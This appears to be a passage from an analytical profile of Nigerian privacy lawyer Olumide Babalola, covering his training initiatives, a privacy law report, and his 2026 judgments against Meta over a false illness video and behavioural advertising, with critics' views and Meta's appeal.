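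Babalola contrasted the European approach, which treats privacy as a fundamental right, with the American one, which developed it as a tort. Nigeria has both approaches. A Lagos statute lets people sue over intrusion on their seclusion, the use of their name or likeness, and publicity about their private life. He knew of no reported case that had applied the statute.

### Universities, training and PrivCon

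On 15 July 2021 Babalola wrote to the National Universities Commission asking it to add data protection to law degrees. He noted that many foreign universities taught it as a separate course, but suggested that law faculties could cover it within human rights, information technology law or intellectual property. TheNigeriaLawyer published the letter in full. DNL Legal and Style has since reported that law faculties are increasingly teaching the subject, but did not credit the letter.

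His firm also set up a website for beginners because young lawyers kept asking him how to enter the field. It carried articles on Nigerian law, a list of pending data protection cases, and information about licensed compliance organisations, training courses and professional certificates, according to TheNigeriaLawyer. Babalola has also taught on a commercial course, according to Legalnaija's *Meet Olumide Babalola, Member of Faculty at the Tech Law Training*. His published profiles do not mention a university teaching post. By 2025 he chaired the Nigerian Bar Association's data protection committee.

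His largest educational project is PrivCon Nigeria, an annual conference that his firm launched at the Muson Centre in Lagos on 22 March 2023. The organisers billed it as the country's first "onsite" privacy conference, so there may have been earlier online ones. TheNigeriaLawyer's *Justice Ibironke Harrison, Uche Obi, SAN, Fejiro Hanu Agboje and Others* gave the first year's theme as the "building blocks" of privacy practice for Nigerian businesses. In 2024 Babalola added awards for "unsung heroes" of the field, he explained in the *PrivCon 2024 Brochure*. The 2025 theme was the connection between privacy and cybersecurity.

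Judges have taken part from the beginning. Justice Harrison of the Lagos High Court was on a panel in 2023, and the organisers chose Abiodun Akinyemi, a Court of Appeal judge, to give the main address at the September 2026 conference. The Sun Nigeria's *Justice Akinyemi delivers keynote on Judiciary’s role in data protection* (2026) announced his subject as the courts' progress "From Unfamiliarity to Competence" in privacy law. Akinyemi had spent 20 years on the Ogun State High Court, and is apparently the judge who in 2020 struck out DRLI's case about the ₦15,000 correction fee.

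### The Nigerian Privacy Law Report

In June 2026, Babalola launched the Nigerian Privacy Law Report, a free electronic quarterly that publishes High Court decisions on privacy and data protection. Most privacy disputes start in the High Courts, and many end there. If no law report publishes a judgment, other lawyers may learn of it only from the people involved or a short news item.

Babalola has relied heavily on such judgments in his own writing, though few readers could have checked the ones he cites. His 2021 article cites a number of unreported rulings by suit number, several of them from DRLI's cases. His 2025 article takes its judicial definition of privacy from an unreported Lagos judgment of February 2024, in a suit between him and Oyinlola Adebayo.

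The dispute over the tweet offering mailing lists for sale illustrates the problem. According to Templars, DRLI won the ruling, but Babalola, who was on DRLI's side, listed the case among those in which the Ogun State High Court wrongly declined jurisdiction over the NDPR. The judge may have accepted one part of the claim and refused another, but only the judgment would show whether that happened.

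Elike reported that the publication would strengthen the rule that courts follow precedent. Its effect on precedent will be limited, because one High Court judge does not have to follow another, but lawyers will be able to show a judge how others have decided the same point and to find conflicting rulings that need an appeal. Babalola argued many of the early cases himself, and the series will be most useful if it includes those he lost.

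The press coverage described it as the first dedicated privacy law report in Africa. TheNigeriaLawyer called it "arguably" the first anywhere, while Elike and Gbadebo called it one of the few known globally. None of them named a rival publication or said they had looked for one.

A law report that names the claimant in a privacy case can spread the information the claimant went to court to protect. Babalola has long argued that law reporters are data controllers and so must process personal data fairly and publish no more of it than they need, a standard that his own law report now has to meet.

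## The Falana judgment against Meta and practice under the 2023 Act

On 16 January 2025 Femi Falana came across a video on a Facebook page named AfriCare Health Centre in which he seemed to be giving an interview about an illness. According to the video, he had been diagnosed at 50 with prostatitis, an inflammation of the prostate gland, and had lived with pain and constant fatigue for more than 16 years. Falana swore in an affidavit that he had never had the disease, TheNigeriaLawyer reported.

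Falana briefed Babalola, whose originating motion is dated 3 February 2025 (reproduced in The NEWS, 2025). He asked the Lagos High Court to declare that Meta had breached section 37 and section 24 of the NDPA, which requires fair processing and accurate data. He also wanted the video deleted and $5 million in damages. He alleged that millions of people had seen the video and that Meta had published it recklessly to attract traffic and advertising revenue, according to The NEWS's *False Illness Claim on Femi Falana* (2026).

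Babalola's earlier privacy suits had mostly concerned how organisations themselves handled data, such as by making marketing calls or charging for corrections. In the Falana case, he asked the court to hold a platform responsible for a video that, according to Meta, a third party had made and posted.

### Why he pleaded privacy

Babalola chose to base the case on privacy rather than defamation, the usual claim when a false statement damages someone's reputation. In Techpoint Africa's *The third party didn’t exist*, he explained that a person's state of health is personal information and that exposing it without consent invades their privacy.

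That explanation fits a leaked medical record better than an invented illness, because the video revealed nothing about Falana's real health. Babalola's stronger argument was false light, the privacy wrong of publicly portraying someone in a misleading way. He also relied on the misuse of Falana's image. The NDPA supported his case too, because its duty to keep personal data accurate covers false information as well as true.

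The fundamental rights procedure let the judge decide on affidavits, and judgment came less than a year after the date of the motion. But it also exposed Falana to the objection that he had presented an ordinary civil claim as a constitutional one. That objection had defeated several of Babalola's earlier clients.

Meta made that objection in June 2025, along with several others. It said it was an American company outside the court's jurisdiction, and that Falana had not obtained the endorsement that the Sheriffs and Civil Process Act requires on court papers served abroad. It described itself as an intermediary, a company that hosts or carries content made by others. It also said it had removed the video on 25 April, after learning of it and before receiving the court papers.

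### Justice Oresanya's reasoning

Justice Olalekan Oresanya gave judgment for Falana on 13 January 2026. He rejected the objection about service on a literal reading of section 97 of the Act, which refers to a writ of summons, because Falana had started his case with an originating motion. He added that fundamental rights actions are in a class of their own, with a procedure that comes from the Constitution and overrides other legislation.

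He held that a single event can be a breach of contract, a tort, a crime and a violation of fundamental rights, and that the injured person, not the defendant, may choose which claim to bring. Babalola had taken a similar view in his 2025 article, which described privacy as both a fundamental right and a claim in tort. But the claimant's freedom to choose does not settle whether the breach of a fundamental right is the main claim, which is the Supreme Court's test in *Tukur*.

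Falana's fame made no difference, because section 37 does not distinguish between public figures and private people. Babalola said this settled "an important misconception" in Nigerian practice, though a High Court judge cannot settle a point for other courts.

The judge defined false light very broadly. He held that publishing a video that says someone has a terminal or contagious disease, without their consent, puts them in a false light whether or not the statement is true. Under his rule, the person can sue without proving harm, and whoever made the statement may be liable without fault. A true statement cannot put anyone in a false light, so he seems to have merged this wrong with the disclosure of private facts. Taken literally, his rule could make a newspaper liable for accurately reporting a president's terminal illness. It also fits Falana's case poorly, since prostatitis is not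 normally terminal or contagious.

The judge held that Meta had breached its duty under section 24 of the NDPA to ensure that material on its platform was accurate. The judge reasoned that the risk of false posts was foreseeable and that a global technology company should have had adequate safeguards. It did not matter whether Meta knew about the video. On that view, prompt removal after a complaint is no defence, and a platform could be liable for a false medical claim from the moment a user posts it.

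He also rejected Meta's argument that the Constitution allows damages only for unlawful detention and the compulsory acquisition of property. He made both declarations and, according to TheNigeriaLawyer, struck out the request for a removal order because the video was already gone. But SCC Online's *High Court of Lagos State awards USD 25 Million damages against Meta* reported that he ordered its removal.

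### The missing publisher

Meta never identified the person behind the AfriCare page, so Justice Oresanya applied the law of agency. He presumed that Meta had acted as an agent for an undisclosed principal, the unknown person who posted the video. He held that an injured person may sue either the agent or the principal, so Falana could sue Meta. If Meta wanted its money back, it could pursue the user under its own terms of service, to which Falana was not a party.

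Babalola gave Techpoint Africa a different explanation of the result. He said his team had looked for the health centre on Facebook and elsewhere and found no such entity and no contact details. They sued Meta expecting it to produce the page's owner in court, but it did not. He argued that an intermediary must stand between two other parties, and that because "the third party did not exist" here, Meta itself must have published the video.

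The two explanations conflict. An agent needs a principal, and Meta could recover nothing from a user who did not exist. The judge confused the point by also calling the principal "non-existent". Somebody made the video and opened the page, even if the name on it was false. Babalola's argument is stronger as a point about evidence. Meta was in the best position to know who had opened the account, so a court could reasonably hold its silence against it. That would still not prove that Meta had made or approved the video.

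Falana did not ask the judge to order Meta to disclose what it knew about the account, though another Nigerian judge has made such an order against X Corp. Disclosure might have led to the person responsible, but it could have been useless if that person had used a false name and a disposable email address.

Press reports gave another reason for Meta's liability. Channels TV's *Alleged Privacy Invasion* reported that Meta was a joint data controller with the page's owner because it monetises pages and controls the algorithms that distribute their content. Much of that report closely follows Babalola's LinkedIn post announcing the judgment. The extracts from the judgment published in TheNigeriaLawyer rely on foreseeable risk and Meta's status as a commercial company, and do not mention revenue from content.

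Chukwuyere Izuogu, a partner at the law firm Streamsowers & Köhn, confirmed in an article published by his firm that the judge treated Meta as a joint controller, but wrote that the point about revenue was at most implicit. The principle that a platform loses its defence by making money from content may therefore come more from Babalola's summary than from the judge's words.

### How much did Falana win?

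Reports of the damages differ by a factor of a thousand. Babalola announced the figure as $25,000, and Channels TV and most other news outlets reported the same amount. TheNigeriaLawyer, which quoted the judgment at length, reported $25,000,000 and wrote the amount out in words. SCC Online, a legal publisher, also gave $25 million.

The lower figure is much more likely. Falana had claimed $5 million, and a judge would not normally award five times what a claimant asked for. Babalola also had no obvious reason to understate the award his own side had won. When Meta appealed, TheNigeriaLawyer itself gave the award as $25,000, without explaining the change. The larger number may come from a typing error in the judgment or in an early report of it. If $25,000 is right, the court awarded Falana 0.5% of his claim.

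### The critics and Babalola's answers

Gbenga Odugbemi, a legal and privacy expert, accepted that Falana had suffered harm but thought the court had used the wrong law. In Techpoint Africa's *Experts raise concerns over Nigerian court’s $25,000 ruling against Meta*, he said the case was about a false statement and an injured reputation, which are matters for defamation or negligence law. He argued that privacy law should not replace those torts merely because it is easier for claimants to use.

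Other critics focused on the finding that Meta was a joint controller, meaning one that decides with someone else why and how to process data. Dirontsho Mohale, founder of Baakedi Professional Practice, objected that the ruling treated Meta as having decided with an unknown person to post the video.

Izuogu developed the same objection, arguing that the uploader alone chose to make the video and that automated checks for harmful content do not make a platform responsible for the purpose of each post. He also pointed out that the judge's two main findings conflict. If Meta had acted as the uploader's agent, under the uploader's control, it would have looked more like a data processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, than a joint controller. He saw no evidence that Meta was a processor or a joint controller.

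This is the most damaging criticism, because it holds even if platforms should be liable. Izuogu's foreign comparisons are weaker. He cited a European Court of Justice decision that the administrator of a Facebook page was a joint controller, because the administrator had helped configure the collection of visitors' data and had benefited from the statistics. He contrasted this with Meta's passive role in Falana's case. But the administrator shared control with Facebook, so the decision hardly shows that Meta is a mere host in everything it does. Meta could still argue that the decision concerned visitors' data, not the data of people who appear in posts.

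He also relied on the legal protection platforms have elsewhere. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. European rules generally protect a host that acts quickly once it knows about unlawful material. Nigeria has no equivalent for privacy claims. As Izuogu acknowledged, Nigeria's Copyright Act 2022 has a notice and takedown system only for copyright works, and the telecoms regulator's rules apply to internet access providers. Justice Oresanya therefore had no statutory immunity to apply, though he could have adopted the principle.

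Babalola conceded that the facts were unusual and that the judgment might not apply to every case. But he rejected the idea that a company escapes responsibility because billions of people use its service. "You can limit liability, but you cannot deny it completely," he said. He also suspected that Facebook had not properly vetted whoever opened the page. He thought platforms could protect themselves by warning users that those who bully others or violate their privacy will be identifiable, and by no longer "shielding wrongdoers".

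Odugbemi replied that difficulty in finding a wrongdoer does not shift liability to a more convenient defendant. The law, he said, does not tell people who "cannot find the speaker" to "sue the microphone". The comparison is unfair to Falana in one respect, since Meta, unlike a microphone, keeps records of who used it. But Odugbemi was right that holding identifying information is different from being responsible for what a user posted.

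He also warned that platforms facing this kind of liability would remove lawful criticism, satire and investigative reporting to avoid being sued. Another privacy expert told Techpoint Africa that the cost could bankrupt small African companies, which have less money than Meta for moderation and legal fees. Both risks depend on other judges adopting Justice Oresanya's reasoning.

The warning about speech is awkward for Babalola, given DRLI's work for bloggers and journalists. Making users easier to identify would help someone in Falana's position, but also an official looking for an anonymous critic. Babalola answered that freedom of expression has limits and that people who violate others' rights must face consequences. A rule requiring platforms to identify users only under a court order would partly protect both interests.

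### Meta's appeal

Meta appealed on 10 April 2026. *Meta Appeals $25,000 Judgment In Falana Privacy Case* (Soyele, 2026) reported that the company had filed eight grounds of appeal at the Lagos Division of the Court of Appeal. Meta argues that the case was really about defamation, that nothing showed it to be the uploader's agent, and that it was not the controller of the data in the video. According to Techpoint Africa's *Meta contests $25,000 Falana judgment, citing jurisdictional flaws*, Meta also says that there was too little evidence that it had created, published or directly controlled the video, and that the damages were excessive.

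It is uncertain whether the argument about defamation would succeed. Falana first requested a declaration under section 37, as the procedure requires, and the Court of Appeal has accepted that the section protects personal data. But in the NIMC case the same court looked beyond the wording of the claim and decided that it was a dispute over a fee presented as a fundamental rights suit. It could reach the same conclusion about a dispute over reputation.

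Meta also complains that it was denied a fair hearing, because the judge raised and decided issues on his own initiative without asking the parties to address them. The reports do not identify the issues. If agency was one of them, the complaint is serious, because the judge relied on agency to hold Meta liable for someone else's video. The appeal was apparently still pending in early December 2026.

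### Contract and behavioural advertising

Babalola won a second judgment against Meta on 25 September 2026, this time over the company's own use of data for behavioural advertising, which selects advertisements based on people's activity. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reported that he appeared for the Laws and Rights Awareness Initiative and five Facebook and Instagram users. The organisation had been his client in several earlier test cases, and he is also listed as one of its trustees.

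The Nigerian regulator, the NDPC, had already pursued Meta over the same practice, opening an investigation in September 2023 and issuing final orders in February 2025. Under a settlement on 30 October 2025, Meta agreed to pay $32.8 million and take remedial steps, and the NDPC agreed to set those orders aside, according to PPC Land. The new application, dated less than two months later, asked a court to rule whether Meta's advertising was lawful.

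The NDPA requires a data controller to have a lawful basis for processing personal data, such as consent or the need to perform a contract. An online shop, for example, needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel, so it can use the address without separate consent. Meta argued that its terms of service made profiling for advertisements necessary to perform its contract with users.

Justice A. F. Pokanu of the Lagos High Court disagreed, holding that accepting general terms when opening an account is different from agreeing to be profiled for advertising. Otherwise, a company could authorize itself to use data in almost any way by mentioning that use in its terms. The way a company earns its money is not necessarily part of what its customers have asked it to do, even if, as Meta could argue, advertising pays for a service they get free.

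The judge also ruled that Meta, not its users, transfers Nigerian data to servers abroad, and that it had done so without authorisation under the NDPA. Meta had to stop unlawfully processing the applicants' data and bring its Nigerian operations into line with the Act. It had eight weeks, until 20 November 2026, to file an affidavit confirming that it had complied.

The applicants had asked for $200 million, half of it in exemplary damages, which are meant to punish. The judge refused the exemplary damages and awarded the naira equivalent of $100,000, plus ₦1 million in costs. For a company of Meta's size, the compliance order could matter far more than the money, although the order relies on Meta's sworn account of its conduct.

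This judgment has a firmer legal basis than Falana's. Meta decides for itself which data to use for advertising, so the judge did not need to presume an agency relationship or hold the company responsible for a third party's purposes. The claim also fits the NIMC appeal ruling better, because it concerns the collection and use of data without consent. The judgment is still a trial court's decision, and Meta can appeal.

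A claimant in Imo State, in the south-east, lost a $25 million privacy suit against Meta. Agbo (2026), in *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Imo*, reported on 28 September that the judge had dismissed the suit because the claimant had not produced enough evidence that the company had violated her privacy or unlawfully processed her data. Babalola's case against Truecaller had failed for a similar reason. In the Lagos advertising case, there was less room to dispute that the profiling took place, because Meta argued that its contract justified it.
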